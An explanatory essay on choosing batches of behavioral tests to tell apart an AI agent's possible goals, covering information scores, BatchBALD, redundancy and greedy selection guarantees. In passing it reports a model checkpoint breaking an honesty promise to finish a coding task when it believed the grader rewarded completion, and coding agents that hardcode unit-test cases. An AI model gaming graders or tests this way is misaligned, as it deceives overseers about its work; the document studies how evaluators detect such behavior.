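# Redundancy in batches of behavioral tests: choosing many tests at once to tell an agent's possible goals apart

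## Why the best individual tests can make a poor batch

Evaluators cannot read a trained agent's goal directly. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the behavior its designers want, but several different goals can lead to the same well-rewarded behavior, so earning reward in training doesn't show which goal the agent has. Behavioral testing is one way to tell those goals apart. An evaluator lists the goals the agent might have, runs the agent in situations where those goals lead to different behavior, and compares what it does with what it would do under each goal. The methods for choosing these situations come mostly from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics, and active learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing which data people should label. Both fields have a standard measure of what one test is worth. But evaluators usually run many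 tests at once, and a set of tests that each score well can be worth much less than one would expect from their individual scores.

### An agent trained to fetch a coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A goal hypothesis is a candidate account of what the agent is pursuing, precise enough to predict its behavior in a given scenario. At least three goal hypotheses fit an agent that does well in the training levels: it wants the coin, it wants to reach the end wall, or it simply moves right.

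A test is a scenario in which the evaluator runs the agent and records its behavior as an outcome, and a single run is a rollout. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random spots, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result with coins in the middle of the level. This counts heavily against the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin, but it doesn't show whether the agent wants the wall or just moves right, because either kind of agent would end up at the wall. A thousand more levels with displaced coins would not separate these two hypotheses. A level with a permeable end wall did separate them, because the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, as an agent that moves right would. The wall had been a serious candidate because the agent's critic, the component that estimates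 future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside it.

The same difficulty arises with language models, because a model whose goal is its grader's approval and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by fine-tuning copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. They gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of about 300 samples when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty.

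How well a test tells goals apart depends heavily on what the evaluator records. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained with the coin always at the right, collected displaced coins in 59.13% of levels. The baseline agent collected them in 55.50%, so the standard agent's rate is little evidence of an interest in coins. Most of the coins evidently lay on the agent's way. Recording whether the agent left its path to get the coin would therefore be more informative than recording whether it got the coin, and would use the same rollouts. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging agents by their conduct as well as their results, describes two coding agents, one that hardcodes the cases in the unit tests and one that repairs the underlying fault. An evaluator who records only whether the tests pass can't tell the two apart.

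### The information score

To compare tests before running them, an evaluator needs the prior probability p(h) of each hypothesis h and the probability p(y | h) of each outcome y if h is true. Averaging p(y | h) over the prior gives p(y), the evaluator's overall probability of y.

Training history is one source for the prior. In the replication just mentioned, an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level later followed the coin anywhere, so an evaluator who knew of such training should assign a higher prior probability to the coin being the goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and this weakens every score below because each depends on the prior.

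Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and an outcome with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. The information score of a test is

H(y) − E[H(y | h)],

where E stands for the average over the prior. The first term is the evaluator's uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator already knew the agent's goal. What is left after the subtraction is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the goal, and a rollout can remove only that part. The score is high when each hypothesis makes a confident prediction and the predictions conflict. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, took the name of their method from this property: Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. As *A Note on "Assessing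 Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out, the same quantity goes by "expected information gain" in experimental design, where it dates back to Lindley in 1956, and by "query by committee" in non-Bayesian active learning.

The second term keeps the score low for tests whose outcomes are random whatever the agent's goal. Suppose a level forks into two identical corridors and the evaluator records which one the agent takes. Under every hypothesis the agent is equally likely to take either, so H(y) and the second term are both one bit and the score is zero. A rule that used only H(y) would give this test the highest score a two-outcome test can get. Houlsby and colleagues describe this failure in maximum entropy sampling, which drops the second term and can repeatedly choose points where the observations are merely noisy. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used BALD to choose galaxy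 images for labeling, notes that however much data the model has seen, the second term has a minimum set by how hard the image is to classify. The score is also zero for the two coding agents above, but there both terms are zero because every hypothesis predicts a pass.

The CoinRun figures illustrate an intermediate score. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be indifferent to coins or to seek them. An indifferent agent picks up the coin in 55.5% of levels, and a coin-seeker does so in 95%, allowing for some deaths on the way. The evaluator then forecasts a 75.25% chance that the agent picks up the coin, and this forecast has an entropy of 0.807 bits. The entropies under the two hypotheses are 0.991 and 0.286 bits, which average 0.639. The score is the difference, 0.17 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect test of the same hypotheses.

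The information score is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so it also equals the expected drop in the evaluator's uncertainty about the hypothesis, H(h) − E[H(h | y)]. Houlsby and colleagues preferred the version in terms of outcomes because the evaluator doesn't have to update beliefs separately for every possible outcome of every candidate test. This hardly matters with four hypotheses, but it determines whether the calculation is feasible when h stands for a neural network's parameters.

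A test's score depends on the hypotheses being compared and the prior over them. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) studies a problem closely parallel to goal testing, choosing environments to infer how a participant plans. One deep environment was the most informative for five of the six planning styles, but shallower ones gave more information per click, and no environment was best for every style and purpose.

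### Many rollouts at once, and the rule of taking the top k

Few evaluators run one test, update their beliefs and then choose the next. If they did, the information score would be nearly all they needed. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, takes a list of scenario descriptions and works on all of them in parallel; a pilot ran 111 descriptions on 14 models. Bloom, a companion tool from Anthropic, generates scenarios for a single behavior and also runs them in parallel, with 100 distinct rollouts in each published suite. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, also starts many samples at once by default and limits their number only to protect the machines and services involved, according to its documentation page *Parallelism*.

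Evaluators run tests in batches mainly to save time. Rollouts of a fixed agent do not depend on one another, so a hundred can take little longer than one if the hardware allows. Batching can also save money. According to UK AISI's *Batch Mode*, model providers typically charge half the normal rate for requests submitted in bulk, but the results can take up to 24 hours. This suits short tests better than long agent tasks, in which every turn may have to wait for another bulk job to finish. Because an evaluator may wait a day for answers, there is good reason to send many tests together.

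A batch is a set of tests chosen together, before the outcome of any of them is known. A round is one cycle of choosing a batch, running it and updating beliefs. The obvious way to fill a batch of size k is top-k selection, which scores each candidate test separately and takes the k highest. For a batch of one, this gives the test with the highest information score, and larger batches need no further calculation. Comparing whole batches looks impractical by comparison, because 1,000 candidate tests can form about 2.6 × 10²³ different batches of ten. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) describes top-k selection as common practice in active learning at the time.

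Choosing the k tests with the highest scores gives the batch with the largest sum of scores. That sum measures the batch's total information only if the information from the individual tests adds up. *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition*, a lecture on the same method, explains that top-k selection fails because this assumption does not hold.

### Four hypotheses and three tests

A small example shows the size of the error. It has four equally likely goal hypotheses, A, B, C and D, and three candidate tests, each with outcome 1 or 0. The table gives the probability of outcome 1 under each hypothesis.

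| Test | A | B | C | D | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.714 bits |
| T1′ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.714 bits |
| T2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.531 bits |

T1 and T1′ both split {A, B} from {C, D}, and each misleads the evaluator in 5% of rollouts. The two tests might be levels with the coin moved to different places. T2 splits {A, C} from {B, D} and misleads in 10%. Error rates of this size are realistic. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of the rollouts that gave it a free choice, so even an evaluator who thinks the agent follows color should expect about one exception in nine.

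The scores come straight from the formula. Before T1 the two outcomes are equally likely, so H(y) = 1 bit. Under any one hypothesis the outcome has probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, with entropy

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits,

and the score is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714. For T2 the entropy under each hypothesis is 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531.

Top-2 selection picks T1 and T1′, whose scores add up to 1.427 bits. But the pair can reveal at most 1 bit, because both tests bear only on whether the true goal is in {A, B} or {C, D}, and a perfect answer to a question with two equally likely answers gives 1 bit.

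The correct measure is the joint information, the mutual information between all the outcomes of the batch together and the true hypothesis:

H(y₁, y₂) − E[H(y₁, y₂ | h)].

Once the hypothesis is fixed, separate rollouts are independent, so the second term is the sum of the individual entropies, 0.286 + 0.286 = 0.573 after rounding. The first term depends on the probabilities of the four possible pairs of outcomes. The probability that both tests give 1 is ½(0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.4525, and the probability that both give 0 is the same. Each of the two mixed results has probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The entropy of this distribution is 1.453 bits, so the joint information is 1.453 − 0.573 = 0.880 bits.

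For T1 with T2, all four pairs of outcomes have probability 0.25, because each hypothesis makes a different pair most likely. Their entropy is 2 bits, and the joint information is 2 − 0.286 − 0.469 = 1.245 bits. These two tests have a lower sum of scores than the other pair of tests but give about 40% more information.

The gap is even wider if the evaluator has to name one hypothesis at the end. After T1 and T1′, the best guess falls in the correct half with probability 0.95, but neither test separates the two hypotheses in that half, so the evaluator names the right one 47.5% of the time. After T1 and T2, the guess is right whenever neither result is misleading, which has probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The second test in the top-2 batch adds about 0.17 bits by increasing confidence about the half, but a single rollout of T1 already gives the same 47.5% chance of naming the right goal.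 The ranking of tests can therefore depend on whether they are scored by bits or by correct identifications. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* also found that the environment with the highest expected information was not always the one that best recovered a participant's planning style.

Picking two of the three tests at random would have done better than top-2 selection. Two of the three possible pairs include T2, so a random pair yields 1.123 bits on average and identifies the right hypothesis 72.8% of the time. T2 also doesn't need to be nearly as good as T1 for the example to work. It would have to give misleading results in more than about 26% of rollouts before T1′ became the more informative test to pair with T1.

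### Redundancy

The redundancy of a batch is the sum of its tests' information scores minus its joint information.

| Batch | Sum of scores | Joint information | Redundancy | Right hypothesis named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T1′ | 1.427 bits | 0.880 bits | 0.547 bits | 47.5% |
| T1 and T2 | 1.245 bits | 1.245 bits | 0 | 85.5% |

When rollouts are independent given the hypothesis, the terms for the individual hypotheses cancel in the subtraction, and the redundancy of a pair reduces to H(y₁) + H(y₂) − H(y₁, y₂). This is the mutual information between the two outcomes, which measures how much the result of one test helps the evaluator predict the result of the other. An evaluator who has seen the result of T1 can predict the result of T1′ correctly 90.5% of the time, but the result of T2 only 50% of the time. Mutual information is never negative, which agrees with the proof by Kirsch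 and colleagues that the joint score never exceeds the sum of the individual scores. The independence assumption would fail if a fault in a simulated environment affected several rollouts alike, unless the hypotheses accounted for the fault.

Statisticians found the underlying problem decades before anyone tested agents for their goals. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, showed by counterexample that the best subset of features need not contain the best single feature. Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, gave an example with two equally likely classes and two experiments. The first experiment had the lower error rate when each was run once, but two runs of the second had a lower error rate than one run of each, which in turn had a lower error rate than two runs of the first.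 Individual rankings can therefore mislead even when there is only one pair of classes to tell apart. The best pair in this example repeated the individually weaker experiment, so repetition is not always wasteful.

### Tests that look alike and tests that divide alike

T1 and T1′ are near-duplicate tests because their outcomes divide the hypotheses in nearly the same way. The definition refers only to the rows of the first table above, so one test could be a platform level and the other a maze. Reversing the outcome labels makes no difference either, since a test with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 divides the hypotheses the same way as T1. Whether two tests are near-duplicates can change with the list of hypotheses. Levels with the coin in two different places are near-duplicates for an evaluator choosing between the coin, the wall and moving right, but may stop being so if the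 evaluator adds the hypothesis that the agent collects only coins close to its path.

Visible similarity is sometimes a fair guide to redundancy. *Human in the Loop* (2019), an account of BatchBALD by OATML, the Oxford group that developed it, shows the information scores of 1,000 handwritten digits for a partly trained classifier. Most of the top scorers are 8s, so top-k selection would mostly pick 8s for a person to label.

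Two tests of an agent's goals can be worded alike and still give different information, or be worded differently and give the same information. Using Petri, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they came across evidence of wrongdoing, then changed the wrongdoing to something explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Some models still tried to report it. The two versions of such a scenario can share nearly every word. An agent that wants to prevent harm should report only the harmful version, while an agent that plays out the familiar whistleblower story will report both, so only the harmless version separates these two hypotheses.

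Builders of scenario collections mostly filter out scenarios that read alike. *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tests language-model agents for misaligned values, compares the background texts of its scenarios with a sentence-similarity model and, when the similarity of two exceeds a threshold, keeps one of them at random. A filter like this could discard the informative scenario in the pair about dumping in the ocean. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of privacy in agents that operate computers, removes a scenario as a near-duplicate only if its prompt closely matches another's and the two also overlap by at least half in the leaks they test for. This filter removed 16 scenarios, and one based on wording alone might have removed more. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) instructs its deduplicating model to compare prompts by their range of possible answers instead of their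 wording, so the model keeps two prompts that share most of their words if they call for different answers.

These rules come closer to the definition, but they still compare scenarios without referring to any list of goals. Observed behavior can't fully replace such a list. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) identified a subset of 300,000 generated scenarios in which even the most similar pairs of queries drew different behavior from models. This is good evidence that scenarios with similar text can produce different results. But two such scenarios may still divide a given set of goal hypotheses in the same way, because responses can differ in ways that are irrelevant to all of the hypotheses. To find out, the evaluator has to write down what each hypothesis predicts for each test, which is the same table needed to calculate the joint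 information.

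## What can be proved about scoring a batch jointly

An evaluator can calculate the joint information of a batch of any size from a table of what each goal hypothesis predicts for each test. The evaluator can also prove how close a simple selection rule must come to the best batch. The proofs depend on one assumption about rollouts.

### The BatchBALD criterion

BatchBALD, the method of Kirsch and colleagues, scores a batch by its joint information. For k tests with outcomes y₁, …, y_k, this is

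I(y₁, …, y_k; h) = H(y₁, …, y_k) − Σ E[H(yᵢ | h)],

where the sum runs over the tests in the batch.

As in the two-test example, the second term is a sum only if outcomes are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, so that p(y₁, …, y_k | h) is the product of the separate p(yᵢ | h). This requires an agent that remembers nothing of its other rollouts, and a later section covers cases where the assumption fails. Batch design generally relies on this assumption, which *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Batch Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) calls the standard observation model. Without it, predictions for the individual tests are not enough to calculate the joint information. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that the calculation would then need an explicit model of how the outcomes vary together.

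In the original method, h stands for the weights of a neural network, but the formula does not require this. *EvoPool* (2026), a method for annotating data automatically, applies the formula to an explicit ensemble and interprets the result as information about which hypothesis explains the data. Someone evaluating an agent's goals can interpret the result the same way.

Maximizing H(y₁, …, y_k) without the second term would bring back the problem of noisy tests for whole batches. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, compared the two criteria on temperature sensors in a research lab. Five sensors chosen for their information about the temperatures of whole areas gave better predictions than 20 chosen for joint entropy. On highway traffic data, maximizing joint entropy produced sets with slightly less information than random ones.

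### Why the sum of the scores is too high

In the redundancy of a pair, the terms that contain h cancel. The same happens for a batch of any size:

redundancy = Σ H(yᵢ) − H(y₁, …, y_k).

The joint entropy of several outcomes never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies, so the sum of the scores is an upper bound on the joint information. The two are equal only when no result in the batch helps to predict the others. The difference between them is the mutual information I(y₁; y₂) for two tests and the total correlation for larger batches. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) gives the proof for any number of tests.

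Kirsch and colleagues picture the information in each outcome as an area. Adding the tests' individual scores counts every overlap more than once, while the joint information measures the total area the tests cover. They also warn against generalizing the measure to the area common to all the tests, because maximizing that area would select tests that are as similar as possible.

### Diminishing returns

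Suppose that the evaluator has already put a set S of tests in the batch and considers adding a test t. The gain in joint information is

H(y_t | S) − E[H(y_t | h)],

where H(y_t | S) is the average uncertainty about t's outcome that would remain after seeing the results of S. Because of the independence assumption, the second term is the same whatever S contains. The first term can only fall as S grows, since extra results never raise the average uncertainty about another outcome. A test therefore never adds more to a larger batch than to a smaller one contained in it, which is the definition of a submodular function. The gain is itself a mutual information, so it is never negative.

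In the four-hypothesis example, T1′ adds 0.714 bits to an empty batch but only 0.167 bits to a batch that contains T1. T2 adds 0.531 bits to either batch, because it tests a different distinction.

Krause and Guestrin, who proved the result for noisy sensors, also gave an example in which it fails. Two fair coins are flipped, and the question is whether they match. Either flip alone gives no information about the answer, but both together determine it. An agent that remembered its previous rollout could produce this pattern if it repeated its first random choice under one hypothesis and switched under another. Choosing tests one at a time would then fail, because neither rollout would appear informative on its own. In *On submodularity of the expected information gain*, Maio and Alexanderian (2025) prove the positive result in a different way for sensors with Gaussian noise, and their proof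 also depends on uncorrelated measurement errors.

### Building a batch one test at a time

Greedy joint selection starts with an empty batch and repeatedly adds the test with the largest gain. With 1,000 candidates and a batch of ten, it calculates 9,955 gains. Comparing every possible batch is impractical even for much smaller pools. Maio and Alexanderian estimate that choosing 10 sensor locations out of 80 this way would take about 10¹² evaluations.

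Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 how much this shortcut can lose, and *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* goes through the argument for BatchBALD. Let J* be the joint information of the best batch of k tests, and suppose that the evaluator has so far chosen a set S with joint information J(S). Adding all k tests of the best batch to S would bring the total to at least J*. By diminishing returns, the gains of those k tests, each added to S on its own, must sum to at least J* − J(S). At least one of them therefore has a gain of at least 1/k of this gap, and the greedy choice is at least as good. Every step closes 1/k of the remaining gap or more, so after k steps

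J(greedy) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] J* ≥ (1 − 1/e) J*,

or about 63% of the best possible. The guarantee is higher for small batches: 75% for two tests, 67% for five and 65% for ten.

Greedy joint selection can miss the best batch. Suppose there are six equally likely hypotheses, numbered 1 to 6, and we choose two of three noise-free tests, where each hypothesis fully determines the outcome. Test X separates {1, 2, 3} from the rest, Y separates {1, 2} from the rest, and Z separates {4, 5} from the rest. X has the highest score, 1 bit against 0.918 for each of the others, so the greedy rule picks X first and then adds Y or Z, for a total of 1.459 bits. Y and Z together divide the hypotheses into three equal pairs and give 1.585 bits. The greedy batch still achieves 92% of the best score, well above the guaranteed 75%.

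Krause and Guestrin proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e in general unless P = NP. Their proof uses a hidden variable made up of n independent yes-or-no facts, which corresponds to 2ⁿ hypotheses, so it doesn't directly apply to an evaluator with a short list of hypotheses. With four hypotheses, only seven different noise-free, two-outcome tests separate any of them, so an evaluator could compare every small batch by brute force.

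A long agent task costs more to run than a single question, so it is natural to rank tests by gain per unit of cost. Krause and Guestrin show that this keeps the 63% guarantee if the evaluator repeats the procedure from every possible starting set of three tests, but the computation then grows with the fifth power of the number of candidate tests. A simpler version guarantees half that percentage, with computation that grows with the square of the number of candidates.

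All of these guarantees are about bits. They don't carry over to the quality of an evaluator's final decision, because the value of information for a decision is not submodular, as *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 90% likely that an agent has the intended goal and has a test that gives the right answer in 80% of rollouts under either hypothesis. One bad result lowers the probability of the intended goal to 69%, so the evaluator's best guess stays the same and is right 90% of the time, as before. Two bad results lower it to 36% and change the guess. With two rollouts the evaluator is right 92.8% of the time, so the second rollout adds 2.8 percentage points although the first added nothing. A greedy rule that scored rollouts by correct guesses instead of bits would give the first rollout a score of zero and stop without running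 any.

### What top-k selection guarantees

Top-k selection also has a weak guarantee: its batch has at least 1/k of the joint information of the best batch of k tests. The batch always includes the test with the highest individual score, s, so its joint information is at least s. A batch's joint information can't exceed the sum of its tests' individual scores, so no batch of k tests can have more than k × s.

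Exact duplicates bring top-k selection down to this bound. Suppose that ten independent yes-or-no questions define 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. The evaluator has ten noise-free versions of a test for the first question, and one test with a tiny error rate for each of the other nine questions. The ten noise-free versions have the highest individual scores, so top-10 selection takes all of them and yields 1 bit. A batch with one test per question would yield almost 10 bits. Greedy joint selection would choose such a batch, because once it has picked one noise-free version, the other nine add no information.

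The loss is smaller when candidates overlap less. The usual measure of overlap is curvature, κ, the largest fraction of its own score that any candidate loses when all the other candidates are already in the batch. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) shows that the sum of k items' scores is at most k / [1 + (k − 1)(1 − κ)] times their joint value. Top-k selection therefore achieves at least the best batch's value divided by this factor. For greedy joint selection, *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (2013) refines the guarantee to (1 − e^−κ)/κ of the best batch's value.

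If every candidate always keeps at least half its score, then κ is at most 0.5, greedy joint selection reaches at least 79% of the best batch's score, and top-10 selection reaches at least 55%. In the pool of T1, T1′ and T2, κ is 0.77, which guarantees that top-2 selection reaches at least 62% of the best pair's score, and it reaches 71%. But a single pair of noise-free duplicates in the pool raises κ to 1 and returns both guarantees to their worst-case values. Large collections of scenarios are likely to contain such pairs, so the refinement will seldom reassure an evaluator who uses top-k selection.

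### A check for any batch

An evaluator can also bound the loss for a particular batch after choosing it. For any batch S,

J* ≤ J(S) + the sum of the k largest gains from adding one more test to S.

The reason is the same as in the greedy proof. Adding the best batch to S would bring the total to at least J*, and the separate gains of its k tests can't sum to more than the k largest gains available. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) traces bounds of this kind to Minoux in 1978. It notes that they hold however the evaluator chose S and can be much tighter in practice than the 63% guarantee. *Influence Maximization in Continuous Time Diffusion Networks* (2012) uses the same bound to judge its greedy selections of the people from whom a message would spread furthest through a network.

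The top-2 batch, T1 and T1′, has joint information of 0.880 bits, and the only remaining candidate, T2, would add 0.531. The best pair can therefore have at most 1.411 bits, so the top-2 batch achieves at least 62% of the best. For T1 and T2, the joint information is 1.245 bits and T1′ would add 0.167, so the bound is again 1.411 and this pair, which is in fact the best, achieves at least 88%. If the evaluator is willing to run the same test twice, each possible repeat must count as a separate candidate.

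The check takes one more pass over the candidates, the same as adding one more test by the greedy rule. It is especially useful when the batch comes from another source, such as a list a domain expert wrote. A remaining test with a large gain also shows which distinction the batch covers poorly.

### The ceiling

A batch's joint information is at most H(h), the evaluator's initial uncertainty about the hypothesis. For M equally likely hypotheses, this is log₂ M bits, or 2 bits for four hypotheses and 6.6 bits for 100. The bound limits how far top-k selection can fall short of the best batch. With four hypotheses and a best individual score of 0.714 bits, top-k selection gets at least 0.714 bits, and no batch can provide more than 2. It therefore always gets at least 36% of the best batch's information, even when 1/k is far lower.

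It also means that the methods converge as batches grow. Suppose the pool contains three versions of T1 and three of T2.

| Tests in the batch | Top-k selection | Greedy joint selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 bits | 0.714 bits |
| 2 | 0.880 bits | 1.245 bits |
| 3 | 0.957 bits | 1.456 bits |
| 4 | 1.488 bits | 1.622 bits |
| 5 | 1.700 bits | 1.743 bits |
| 6 | 1.820 bits | 1.820 bits |

The gap is widest at three tests, where top-k selection has filled its whole batch with versions of T1, and it closes quickly once top-k selection reaches T2. The batch size needed to reach T2 depends on the number of near-duplicates at the top of the ranking. If the pool held 100 versions of T1, a top-100 batch would still give less than 1 bit.

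### Calculating the joint information

The calculation uses a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each combination of outcomes. For one test, the rows are just the probabilities of its outcomes. To add a test, the evaluator splits every row into one row per outcome of the new test and multiplies each entry by the probability of that outcome under the hypothesis in its column. Extending T1 by T2 gives:

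| Outcomes of T1 and T2 | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.25 |

The last column is the average over the prior. Its entropy, here 2 bits, is the first term of the criterion. The second term depends only on each test's own average entropy, which the evaluator can calculate once at the start. Kirsch and colleagues store the table for the tests already in the batch, so trying a new candidate takes a single matrix multiplication.

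The table grows exponentially with batch size, since a batch of k tests with c possible outcomes each has cᵏ rows. Kirsch and colleagues worked with images of single digits, which have ten possible labels, so four images already have 10,000 combinations. They calculated the entropy exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and after that estimated it from 10,000 randomly sampled combinations. This Monte Carlo estimate keeps only the sampled rows and weights them to represent the whole table.

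Two-outcome tests are much easier, since 13 of them have only 8,192 combinations of outcomes. With four hypotheses and 1,000 candidates, exact greedy selection of ten two-outcome tests takes about eight million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. This requires outcomes to fall into a few categories, so if each rollout produces a whole transcript, the evaluator first has to sort transcripts into a small number of types and loses whatever information the types leave out.

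Two general shortcuts reduce the number of gains to calculate. Lazy greedy selection, described in *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025), relies on the fact that gains never rise as the batch grows, so an old gain is an upper bound on the current one. The evaluator recalculates the gain of the candidate with the highest old gain and selects it if the new gain still exceeds every other candidate's old gain. After choosing T1, for instance, the evaluator would recalculate the gain of T1′, which falls from 0.714 to 0.167, and then that of T2, which stays at 0.531. The evaluator would then select T2 without recalculating the gain of any candidate whose old gain was lower. This produces the same batch as ordinary greedy selection. The method in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) instead calculates gains for only a random sample of the candidates at each step. This lowers the guarantee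 slightly, to 1 − 1/e − ε, but the total number of evaluations no longer depends on the batch size. For 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.1, it is around 2,300.

### Sampling results for the tests already chosen

The lecture *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* reports that sampling combinations of outcomes performs poorly in practice for neural networks, and that users of BatchBALD commonly choose batches of seven or fewer. It also reports that selecting ten images this way takes 566 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for top-k selection, and that selecting 100 takes about an hour and a half.

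Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, attribute the difficulty to the number of networks needed to represent the evaluator's uncertainty. In their example, all 2ᵏ combinations of k labels are equally likely, but each network puts nearly all its probability on one combination. The number of networks needed therefore grows exponentially with batch size, and once k reaches 10 or 20, an average over a few hundred sampled networks misses most of the combinations.

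Hu and Mussmann's alternative avoids joint probabilities for the whole batch. It draws possible results for the tests already chosen, updates the model as if these results were real, and calculates ordinary single-test scores for the remaining candidates. It repeats this for several sets of imagined results and averages the scores. They apply the method to a score that measures information about future predictions, but it also works for joint information, because the joint information gained by adding a test equals the test's expected information score given the results of the tests already chosen. Updating a neural network on each imagined result requires retraining, but updating a list of M hypotheses only requires multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood it assigns to the result and rescaling the M probabilities to sum to 1.

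Krause and Guestrin had used the same kind of sampling for sensors and worked out how many samples it takes. For a two-outcome test, about 1,000 sets of imagined results are enough to estimate the remaining uncertainty to within 0.05 bits with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the batch. But errors add up over a batch. If each gain is accurate to within ε, the greedy guarantee for a batch of k tests falls by up to 2kε. For ten tests and ε = 0.05, that is one bit, or half of what there is to learn about four hypotheses. Reducing the loss to 0.1 bits would take about 100 times as many samples. This worst case seems far from typical. When Krause and Guestrin increased the number of samples in their experiment, the batches they found did not become noticeably more informative.

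### Approximations from pairs of tests

Another way to cut the cost is to estimate redundancy from small groups of tests. Kirsch (2023), in *Speeding Up BatchBALD*, expands the joint information in the same way as one calculates the area of overlapping shapes:

Σ I(yᵢ; h) − Σ I(yᵢ; yⱼ) + Σ I(yᵢ; yⱼ; y_l) − …

The second sum runs over pairs of tests, the third over triples, and so on. The k-BALD family stops the expansion at groups of k tests, so k is not the batch size here. 1-BALD is top-k selection. 2-BALD also subtracts the redundancy of every pair, which requires only a table of outcomes for two tests at a time. Kirsch reports that 2-BALD chose batches of ten digits in 2 minutes, compared with 30 for BatchBALD, and produced an equally accurate classifier. For batches of five, both methods took a minute.

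Rubashevskii and colleagues independently developed the same pairwise approximation under the name Large BatchBALD. They calculate the mutual information for every pair in the pool once and reuse it throughout the selection, so a larger batch adds little selection time. Selecting ten images took 18 seconds and selecting twenty took 20, compared with 269 and 839 seconds for BatchBALD. Their printed formula sums over all i ≠ j, so it counts each pair twice, while Kirsch's counts each pair once. The printed version would give T1 and T1′ a score of 0.33 bits instead of 0.88.

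Pairwise scores are unreliable when several tests share the same information. Three versions of T1 have a joint information of 0.957 bits, but 2-BALD gives them 3 × 0.714 − 3 × 0.547 = 0.50 bits, less than it gives two versions. It gives four versions −0.43 bits. Kirsch observed this problem on the digits. In larger batches, the images that had been most informative got the most negative scores, and 2-BALD selected uninformative images and did worse than random selection.

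The same thing would happen to an evaluator whose batch contains two versions each of T1 and T2. A third version of T1 would actually add 0.077 bits and a third version of T2 would add 0.120 bits, but their pairwise gains are −0.38 and −0.11. 2-BALD would instead select the level with two identical corridors, whose outcome is random under every hypothesis, because its pairwise gain is exactly zero.

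Kirsch suggests calculating 3-BALD as well and ending the batch when the two scores diverge. For three versions of T1, the scores are 0.50 and 0.957, a clear warning. Kirsch also suggests removing from the pool every candidate whose redundancy with the chosen tests exceeds a threshold, and stopping when no candidates are left. This would prevent the descent into noise, but it would also rule out repeating a test on purpose.

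### Short lists of hypotheses and neural-network weights

Most of the difficulties with BatchBALD arise because a neural network has too many possible weight settings to list. Kirsch and colleagues approximate them with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one trained network to produce slightly different versions of it, each treated as a hypothesis. The versions have to stay the same for every image in the calculation, but standard software draws new ones each time it is called. *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* shows that the scores then vary more between sets of versions than between images, so the choice of image is essentially random.

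With an explicit list, each column of the table is one of the hypotheses, so the average over them is exact and no retraining is necessary. *EvoPool* shows that the approach extends to fairly long lists, handling up to 300 ensemble members and ten outcomes per example with 500 Monte Carlo samples. The computation for its sampling step grows only linearly with batch size. An evaluator with a dozen hypotheses and two-outcome tests will rarely need the pairwise approximations.

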